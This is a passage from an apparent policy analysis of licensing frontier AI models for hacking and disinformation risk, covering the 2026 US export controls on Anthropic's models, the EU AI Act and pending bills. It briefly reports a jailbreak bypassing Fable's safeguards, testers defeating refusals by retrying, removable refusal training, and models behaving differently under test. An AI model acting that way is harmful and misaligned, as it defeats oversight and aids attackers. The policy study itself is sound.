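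### Drugs and aircraft as models

*Certified Safe* suggests that AI may now be at a point similar to the one US drug regulation reached in the late 1930s. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

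Drug and aircraft regulators have methods that an AI agency could borrow. Drug companies test a product in phases and need permission for each, which resembles staged access. Experimental aircraft fly under a special certificate with extra restrictions, which Anderljung and colleagues cite as a precedent for regulating development. Regulators can also act after approval, as the FAA did in 2024 when it grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft pending inspection.

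The comparison with aviation is weaker for tests. One FAA rule requires a two-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent from 400 feet above the runway, which an inspector can measure. Nobody has an agreed equivalent for a model that might help deceive a foreign ministry, and tests of hacking ability go out of date within months.

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell made a related objection in 2024, quoted in *Certified Safe*, that approval regulation belongs to a world of "large samples and well-defined risks". A drug regulator can estimate the chance of heart trouble from trials and past cases, but there is no comparable record for estimating the chance that a model will help someone break into a command system. *Certified Safe* replies that a regulator might not need exact probabilities if it required developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.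 That requirement could work for security measures, but it does not settle whether an agency should refuse a particular model.

AI models also have no fixed use. A regulator can weigh a drug's side effects against its benefit for a particular illness, but one customer may use an AI model to write letters while another uses the same model to write exploits. *Certified Safe* proposes approving a model for a particular setting, such as use by trusted employees, which limits who uses the model but not what they use it for.

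A company can cheat even when the tests are good. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving. According to *Certified Safe*, Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from one requirement and hid what it knew about unsafe systems. In 2021 it had to pay more than $2.5 billion. An AI agency with fewer experts and newer tests could expect at least as much trouble, and an AI model might also behave differently under test without anyone having planned it.

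A licensing body would also have less time than the US drug regulator, the FDA, whose experts have six to ten months to review an application. If hacking ability kept growing at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the best models' time horizon would more than quadruple in ten months. An approval process that slow would leave licensed models far behind any outside the rules.

### Who has to prove what

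Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal, the developer must prove that its model is safe, secure and of net benefit to the public. If the developer can't, the agency must prohibit the release.

Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts to break into a test network. As shown earlier, it might still succeed a quarter of the time. The developer must then pay for more attempts or accept restrictions if it has the burden of proof, but the model goes on sale if the agency has it.

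For hacking, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the model, the training records and the money to run several hundred attempts. For disinformation, the government should have to show that a model adds to the danger before restricting it, because no developer could prove that a chatbot will never help deceive an official, and even the crisis exercise described earlier would need 1,600 retired officials.

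The law would also have to specify how much proof of safety is enough. It could not simply require a model to be "safe", because even a good test leaves some doubt about a model that passes.

### A worked decision

Suppose developers apply to release 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. A test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others.

dangerous models flagged = 0.8 × 5 = 4

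safe models flagged = 0.1 × 95 = 9.5

On average, the test flags 13.5 of every 100 models, 4 of them dangerous, and misses 1 dangerous model. A flagged model therefore has about a 30 percent chance of being dangerous (4 in 13.5), and a model that passes still has about a 1.2 percent chance (1 in 86.5). If the law required a chance below 1 percent, the agency could not approve any model on the basis of this test.

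The sensible decision also depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the expected harm that holding back a dangerous model would prevent, and C the cost of holding back any model. The agency should hold the model if:

p × H > C

H has to be more than about 3.4 times C for a flagged model, and more than 86.5 times C for a model that passed. The table shows these thresholds at three illustrative costs.

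| Cost of holding one model | Hold flagged models if H is above | Hold every model if H is above |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $68 million | $1.7 billion |
| $100 million | $338 million | $8.7 billion |
| $500 million | $1.7 billion | $43 billion |

Suppose a dangerous model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a crisis that costs $1 trillion, and holding it back would remove that chance. Holding it back then avoids an expected loss, H, of $1 billion. The agency should hold the flagged models and release the rest if a delay costs $100 million, but release every model if a delay costs $500 million.

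Now suppose that, nine times out of ten, an attacker who was denied this model could do the same damage with another one. H then falls to $100 million. A delay that costs $100 million is no longer worthwhile, even for a flagged model, but one that costs $20 million still is. Short delays are therefore easier to justify than long ones when attackers have good alternatives.

A second test would reduce false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the agency would hold 3.2 dangerous models and about 1 safe one. It would release about 8.5 safe models that it would otherwise have held, but also an additional 0.8 dangerous ones. With H at $1 billion and C at $100 million, the second test saves $935 million in delays and adds $800 million in expected harm, so it is barely worth doing. It would be worth even less if both tests tended to flag the same safe models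 by mistake, because the second would then clear fewer of them.

The calculation is least helpful for nuclear war, the danger that worried Chaudhry and Klein most. If the agency values the damage at $100 trillion and keeps the chance at 1 in 1,000, H is $100 billion and the agency should hold every model at any cost in the table. At a chance of 1 in 10 million, H is $10 million and it should hold none. Nobody has the data to choose between those two probabilities. The agency would do better to look for evidence about a particular route to a command system, such as a working attack on a satellite operator's network.

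### Conditions, changes and appeals

An agency could approve most models with conditions, rather than refuse them or allow unrestricted release. The first condition would be to secure the weights, since a thief who has them can ignore every other condition. Smith suggests secure facilities, limits on who can access the model and programmes to detect disloyal employees. *Certified Safe* proposes grading data centres by the strength of the attackers they can keep out, and allowing more capable models only in the better-protected ones.

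The company would also have to monitor how people use the model and report serious incidents to the agency. These reports should include near misses, such as an AI agent that looks for a way into a government website and doesn't find one. The licence could require the company to report an attempted attack on a military network within hours, so that the government could warn the other side before it drew the wrong conclusion.

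Licence conditions can be broad principles or specific rules. Rules are easier to enforce but quickly become outdated. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators start mainly with principles, supervise closely how companies apply them, and add rules as they learn more. This advice fits security and monitoring well, because developers know most about their own systems. It fits decisions to refuse a licence less well, because a company that loses a product launch will want to know exactly which requirement it failed.

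Developers also change models after release. *Certified Safe* would have them notify the agency and repeat some of the tests while customers keep using the model. ControlAI's proposal would automatically approve an application that is substantially similar to a licensed one, with no significant upgrade in capability. But someone has to measure any change in capability, because a more capable version may keep the old name, as Claude Mythos Preview did.

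The agency could run a short, fixed set of hacking tasks on every update and require new approval if the score rises by more than a stated amount. It should compare each score with the licensed version's, or a developer could make a large change through many small updates without needing new approval. It should also retest unchanged models from time to time, because new software tools can make an old model more capable.

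Suspending a model is straightforward when it runs on the company's own computers, but a complete shutdown could also disable the defences of a hospital or satellite operator that depends on the model. The agency could first block hacking tasks for customers whose identity the company has not checked, and order a full shutdown only if that fails.

Developers should be able to appeal licensing decisions. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), procedural due process requires the US government to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. A licensing law should therefore specify whether permission to train a model gives the developer any right to release it. The law could let emergency suspensions take effect immediately, with a hearing within days, and allow a lawyer with a security clearance to see classified test results for the developer.

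### Objections and replies

In 2023 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against licensing AI at all in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They compared licensing to nuclear non-proliferation, because only licensed companies could build the most advanced models, and said this restriction would benefit only the companies already in the lead.

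Falling training costs support the doubts about feasibility. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that training a model with the abilities implied by its threshold, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, will cost $1 million by 2028. No agency could supervise everyone with $1 million. But a licence meant to give suppliers a few months to fix their software does not have to keep an ability rare for ever. The objection is much stronger against ControlAI's plan, which would have to keep working as costs fell.

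The objection that licensing would concentrate power is harder to dismiss. The cost of testing alone would probably not keep a new company out, because an audit costs so little compared with training a frontier model. Delay could hurt more, since a new company, unlike an established one, may have no other products to sell while it waits. *Certified Safe* says subsidies and extra help from the agency would easily solve the problem for small companies. That seems too optimistic, because the paper also reports that companies with many products tend to get faster approvals and face lighter demands for evidence, and a subsidy would not give a newcomer their reputation.

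An agency also needs people who understand the models. According to *Certified Safe*, the FAA has more than 1,400 engineers, scientists and other experts for aircraft certification alone, while only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates work in government. Guha and colleagues warn that a new AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies. They think incident reports and outside audits would let the government learn about risks without drastically expanding its own capacity.

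*Certified Safe* predicts that the number of applications will stay manageable because few companies can afford to train frontier models. The number will stay manageable only if the agency keeps raising its threshold as computing gets cheaper.

Regulators who depend on companies for expertise may come to share their interests, a problem known as regulatory capture. To reduce this risk, Anderljung and colleagues suggest using independent experts, rotating staff regularly, and requiring officials to wait before working for companies they regulated. Regulators can also depend on companies for money. In 2024, company fees paid for $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety. ControlAI suggests that companies could fund its agency in a similar way, but there are about five frontier laboratories, and losing one could remove a large share of the budget, so ordinary public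 funding would be safer.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company that expects to need more approvals has a strong reason to behave well, which helps the regulator. *Certified Safe* suggests the same would be true of AI companies, because their models soon fall behind and the replacements would need approval too. The incentive would be weakest when a company believed that one model could put it permanently ahead, which is also when secret internal use would be most tempting.

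The most important objection for command systems is that a licence may weaken defenders. Anderljung and colleagues note that AI could eventually help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders can find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. If the agency withholds a model from everyone, suppliers to the armed forces lose a tool for fixing flaws in their products, while a foreign intelligence service may have a similar model.

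The best reply is staged access, in which the developer first gives the model to organisations that maintain important software, and releases it more widely after they have had time to repair that software. Developers have already tried this without a licensing law. In September 2026 OpenAI gave Astra to a limited group of organisations first, and the version it then released to the public refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic has also restricted access to its Mythos models.

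A licence could make such a stage compulsory and say who qualifies, though choosing the trusted partners would give the government considerable power over the companies involved. Large software firms would probably come first, so the rules should reserve places for smaller ones, such as the contractor that maintains a satellite operator's modems. Every additional user makes a leak more likely, and an attacker who stole one account could use the model before most targets had repaired their systems. The licence should also set a date for wider release, so that a temporary advantage for defenders does not become a permanent one for a few large companies. The agency could postpone that date only by identifying flaws that still needed time to fix.

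## The legal power to stop a release, and its use in 2026

Staged access is voluntary for developers unless a government can compel it. No US statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. Yet in June 2026 the US government used export law to force Anthropic to take two models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI held back one of its own at the government's request.

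### The laws already available

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo written while President Biden's AI order was in force, surveys the laws a president could use without new legislation from Congress. According to the memo, these laws could not support a complete licensing system, though several could provide part of one.

**The Defense Production Act** dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry in the interests of "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly broadened. Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 to make developers of powerful models with both civilian and military uses report to the Commerce Department on their training runs, weight security and red-teaming results. The order did not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according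 to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Critics of Biden's order objected that the Act is about producing goods, not restricting them. According to the memo, that argument is weak, though continuous reporting was unusual because earlier surveys under the Act had covered an industry at a single point in time.

The Act also contains a stronger power to allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory the government could reserve scarce chips for developers that met its safety requirements. But no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used a related power to get masks and ventilators made faster. In 2019 Congress renewed the Act only until September 2025, so any use in 2026 would depend on a later extension.

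**Export controls** work much faster. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export because of how a foreign buyer might use the product. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about selling certain chips to China and Russia.

American law also defines "export" broadly enough that showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as one. However, export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to dealing with an American who misuses a model. They also generally do not cover software that its developer has published for anyone to use.

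**Procurement** gives the president influence over companies that want government business. He could require every AI contractor to keep its largest models private until outside experts had certified them, and courts have usually been lenient about such conditions. A company could avoid them by giving up federal contracts. To make that harder, the government could forbid its contractors to deal with any company that refused the conditions. A developer that rents computing power from a federal contractor would then have little choice but to comply. The memo calls this ban novel and aggressive but probably lawful.

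For disinformation, the closest existing power is the Federal Trade Commission's authority to sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. The commission has acted against companies that used AI to run fake social media accounts. It can also pursue companies that give others the means to deceive, and some of its settlements have required companies to delete models built on illegally collected data. But it works case by case, and its experience is in protecting consumers rather than foreign ministries.

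### From the June order to the August framework

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos and gave it first to selected partners so that they could repair their software. The White House responded by drafting an executive order. In earlier drafts, it asked for 90 days of early access to new models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump called off the first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

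Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, asks for up to 30 days. Under the voluntary arrangement in Section 3, the government and the developer also choose the "trusted partners" who get the model before the public does.

Section 3 of the White House order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only the meaning of Section 3, so it is not a promise that the government will not block releases. Section 5 leaves intact the powers that other laws give to government departments, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

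The Commerce Department used that power ten days later. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreign nationals, including those working at Anthropic. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. According to Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, which bypassed Fable's safeguards and gave users the hacking ability of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses.

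Anthropic then disabled both models for all its customers, probably because it could not quickly establish every user's nationality. As a result, an order about foreigners also cut off Americans. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) identifies the order as an "is informed" letter and calls it the first direct use of American export controls on the weights of an AI model.

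On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some approved American organisations. On the same day OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview instead of opening it to everyone as planned. OpenAI said that the government had asked for the change and that the company had told officials who the early users were. Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

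The controls on Anthropic ended on 30 June, after 18 days. In a letter described in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. He also listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks in the models and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models
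- tell the government about malicious activity.

The second commitment is the most important because it also covers models that did not yet exist. A temporary restriction had produced a lasting obligation for one company but no rule for its competitors.

The government finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not make it public. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed the framework was final but gave no details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that none of them had seen the details of the final version before a White House briefing on 4 August. According to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, an official told Axios that the White House would not publish information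 merely because it was unclassified.

The framework was still secret on 10 September. Neither the administration nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether one had taken place. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive".

### Whether this amounted to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest argument for the claim in its title. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He writes that after the Commerce Department had shut down Anthropic's models, every other developer had reason to treat a government request as an order.

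The developers' complaints partly support him. Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI added that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. These complaints suggest that OpenAI felt it had to comply, though a company that had lost sales to a delay would probably complain anyway.

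Conner also calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the June order. This overstates the legal conflict, because the disclaimer never restricted export law, but it is fairer as a political claim. No one who read the disclaimer would have expected the government to remove two models from sale within two weeks.

The restriction on Anthropic was a legal licensing requirement, since Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required". The requirement formally applied to exports, but for 18 days it effectively banned general release.

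GPT-5.6 is a weaker case because OpenAI had no known legal duty to wait. The arrangement was closer to informal permission, backed by a real threat. There is too little public evidence to judge how the framework has worked since August. The best evidence that it is voluntary would be a developer that declined a review, released a powerful model and suffered no consequences. Another sudden export restriction on a company that had not taken part would be the best evidence that it is not voluntary.

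If companies really are free to refuse, the most important developer might not take part in the framework, a weakness the Congressional Research Service pointed out in July. Otherwise, the country has a licensing system without the protections that a licensing law would normally contain. The table compares the three cases on five of these protections.

| Protection | Mythos and Fable | GPT-5.6 | Framework since August |
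|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | None known | None known | Kept secret |
| Reasons | A jailbreak, described in outline | The model's advanced abilities | No duty to publish results |
| Deadline | None announced; ended after 18 days | None announced; cleared after 12 days | Up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners |
| Appeal | Very little court review | No formal order to challenge | No enforceable rights under the June order |
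| Equal treatment | Anthropic said other models had similar weaknesses | Outsiders could not tell | Outsiders cannot tell |

The government did fairly well on speed. The restriction lasted eighteen days, which is shorter than almost any licensing procedure, and the delay could have been worthwhile if suppliers had used it to repair their software. But nobody outside the negotiations could have predicted how long it would last, so companies outside them could not plan around it.

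The weakest part of the system was a company's ability to appeal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the ordinary court review of government action, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. The June order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government. If a company thinks officials have misjudged its model, its main option is to negotiate, so the outcome may depend on its relationship with those officials.

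### Secrecy and the fear of retaliation

Anthropic's relations with the administration had been poor since February. According to the Center for American Progress, the company had tried to negotiate a contract to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified systems. The government labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier it considers a danger to security, and defended that decision in court. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

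No public evidence shows that the export controls were a punishment. The government gave a technical reason, Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model too. Conner himself accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. However, Anthropic claims that other models were equally easy to misuse. Comparing the models' test results could settle much of this, but the government has not published any.

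This matters more for AI than for most products because the government has several interests in the same model. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The government is therefore a customer of the companies whose products it can hold back. An official who wants better contract terms could hint that the next review might take longer.

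Conner also describes how a president could use the system for party or family advantage. Before an election, the government could count the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. It could also delay one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that either has happened. If one did happen under secret rules, those harmed might never find out.

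Concern about the secrecy extends well beyond Trump's opponents. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 28 organisations asked him on 9 September to publish the framework. They included the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns against regulation. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but wanted the rest published, including the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They argued that rules only the largest companies have read put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

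Secrecy makes sense for the test questions and weaknesses in military networks, but not for the length of a review, the criteria for choosing trusted partners or the procedure for objecting to a decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the classified criteria are also not subject to the public comment that usually precedes a federal standard. A government could publish the procedure, let outsiders comment on it and still keep the tests classified.

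### Europe's power to act after release

The European Union gained the power to stop models on 2 August 2026, the day after the American framework was due. A developer can sell a general-purpose model there without a licence. If the model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must assess and reduce the risks. The Commission can then intervene if something seems wrong.

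Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its interface or source code for this. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

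A company that refuses access or ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The company has a right to be heard before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

The EU has a formal version of the deal that Anthropic made with Lutnick. A developer can offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them binding by a decision and close the case. The difference is that the Act sets out the Commission's powers and the developer's rights in advance.

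The main weakness of the European approach for command systems is that a recall can come too late to protect them. If a model helps someone write an exploit in its first week on sale, a recall in its third month will not undo the damage. The Commission also does not run any country's military networks, so it is poorly placed to judge whether a model could break into one. Its powers are better suited to a danger that builds gradually, such as the growing use of a model for disinformation campaigns, than to a sudden jump in hacking ability.

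By contrast, the American intervention was quick, and an intelligence agency was available to assess the threat, but the company had few rights. A law could combine the strengths of both approaches by letting the government briefly delay the release of models with dangerous hacking ability, and requiring reasons and a court hearing for any longer delay.

### What Congress might enact

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed such a law. The main federal development in the autumn was another voluntary measure, an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with Trump on 29 September. The accord relies largely on internal and external auditors and gives no agency the power to refuse a release. It left open the possibility of regulation later, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has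 described the approach as "self-policing".

Several bills would create a legal power to stop a release. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose main text dates from July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would require auditors to be licensed, but companies could still release models without a licence or prior approval.

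The emergency power would work in two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. It has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing the Secretary has to show the company the evidence and has the burden of proof.
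2. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons. Renewing it requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must publish final orders, apart from sensitive passages, and must send every order to Congress within three days.

The bill would have given Anthropic much of what it lacked in June. The order would have had to describe the danger and state what would end the restriction. But courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it. The dispute over Mythos and Fable took 18 days, so a similar restriction under the bill could begin and end without a judge considering it.

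The bill would also be more useful for protecting command systems than the state laws it resembles. It sets the same minimum level of harm, but it covers a model that helps a person develop a cyber weapon, provided the help is not publicly available. An attack would therefore count even if a human directed it throughout. The bill's emergency orders extend to models that a developer later trains on the restricted model's output, which would make distillation a less attractive way to avoid the orders. Its definition of catastrophic risk still does not include deceiving a government.

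Other proposals differ mainly in who could stop a model and when:

- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against dangerous systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors. He introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.
- **The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act**, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would make developers submit powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before they could sell them, as described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
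- **A draft by Senate negotiators** would give the government power to block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- **Anthropic's own draft bill** would let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. It would bar every other federal agency from suspending one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
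- **The National AI Charter Act**, a framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October, is the closest to full licensing. AI companies would need a public charter, renewed every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. It is not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

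The American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, would also contain a mandatory requirement, according to Mills.

Anthropic clearly has an interest in making itself harder to shut down. Its idea is still a reasonable answer to the fear of retaliation, because a judge with no contracts with AI companies would decide whether the danger was real. Going to court would take time, though judges in other areas of law can grant urgent orders within hours. The draft also requires a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and officials might struggle to prove this when a model's victims are still unknown. A lower standard of proof for a first delay of two or three weeks would suit hacking risks better.

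Some developers now want binding rules. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. This is consistent with OpenAI's complaint about GPT-5.6. A large company can adapt to a known rule more easily than to a phone call from the White House, and it can afford compliance costs that a smaller competitor cannot.

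Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. Most of the executive action the roundup describes concerned chips. On 16 November, for example, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres abroad.

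A law is far from certain. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed which core ideas to include or whether federal rules should replace state ones. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to proceed, and Trump can veto anything that passes. Some proposals do have Republican sponsors, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act. A narrow emergency power seems more likely to pass than anything like Jayapal's charter, because it has support from both parties and would not affect most releases.

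### Free speech

Any law that stops a release may also conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, where the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software, reasoning that source code can be a form of expression.

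A developer that wants to publish its model's weights could make the same argument. The government's best reply is that programmers read source code to learn how something works, but nobody can read billions of numerical weights. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, this difference makes it easier to justify restricting weights, although the law is unsettled. The government's position is stronger when a company keeps the weights private and sells access, as with Mythos and Fable, because proprietary software has long been subject to export controls without much constitutional difficulty.

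Courts also care about procedure. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and that a court must decide promptly. If judges treated an AI model as speech, a licensing law without a deadline or a quick hearing would probably fail that test. The provisional orders in the FRONTIER Act might be vulnerable too, since they could last for weeks before a court reviewed them.

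Restrictions based on a model's hacking ability are the easiest to defend, because examiners can test that ability without judging whether what the model wrote is true. The government would be regulating what the model can do to a computer, much as it regulates other hacking tools.

Misinformation is far more difficult, because someone has to decide what is false. American law gives officials no general power to decide this. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to exclude false statements as a category from constitutional protection. Fraud and defamation are still illegal, but they involve a specific harm to a specific victim, and a court considers that harm after the event.

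Trump's video of an unconfirmed attack on Kharg Island could create a conflict for an agency that answers to him. If the agency were reviewing a new model for misinformation, and the model told users that the attack probably never happened, the agency would have to mark the model down, contradict the president or avoid the question. None of these responses would help it determine whether the model could start a war.

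Even without a formal demand from the agency, a developer waiting for approval could guess which answers officials would like and train its model to give them. Conner fears that the administration might secretly demand political changes to a model as a condition of release, and he points to its order against "woke AI" as a sign of its interest in models' answers. Secret reviews would make such influence hard to prove, and users, whose access to information would suffer, would have no decision to challenge.

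Chaudhry and Klein's proposal is open to this objection because it would have the licensing regime evaluate the spread of misinformation. Congress could reduce the problem by limiting the agency to testing a few abilities that examiners can check with invented facts, such as impersonating a particular official or forging a satellite image. It could also forbid the agency from scoring a model's answers about real events, and require it to publish any change it asks a developer to make. Even with those limits, a power to block releases over disinformation would be easier to abuse than a power to block them over hacking, and there is weaker evidence that blocking frontier models would prevent the harm. A law that covered only hacking would lose little protection and avoid most of the constitutional risk.

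## Models a national licence does not reach

A government with the power to block the release of models that are good at hacking could use it only on developers under its jurisdiction. People could still use models they had already downloaded, other countries could keep building their own, and armed forces could use civilian models under separate rules.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, improve the filters or withdraw the model, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Anyone with the weights can often reverse the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers didn't need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. When it refused a hacking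 task, they got past the refusal by trying a few more times.

A licence therefore has to come before publication, and it only works on developers that must obey the agency. The strongest open-weight models of mid-2026 came from Chinese companies. Even the voluntary American review has so far left out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

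The value of licensing closed models depends on how soon open models catch up with them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

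AISI measured only hacking ability. In July it estimated that two leading Chinese models lagged by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. It also says the results don't predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Its testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the results probably understate those models' abilities slightly.

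Newer results are mixed. In July the British and American government testing institutes examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to be published. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so in 20 on average. But it finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after AISI first reported that a model could do so.

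Kimi K3's average was close to that of Opus 4.6, released in February, which puts the lag in typical performance at about five months. The lag was shorter when measured by the best attempt, which matters more to an attacker who can keep trying. Repeated attempts are cheap, since AISI estimates that one run of The Last Ones costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, or about $2,300 for 50 runs.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the true gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would raise Epoch's general estimate from four months to nearly eight. The post concedes that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers sometimes run open models through outside hosting companies that degrade their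 performance. Four to seven months is a reasonable working range, but it could be too short or too long for a model that makes an unusually large jump.

Tom Uren (2026) went further in a June article for Lawfare, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, that governments can no longer confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. The Kimi K3 results, published a month later, suggest that he was too quick to call the debate moot, because the best closed models still had a clear lead, though an agency could not expect it to last.

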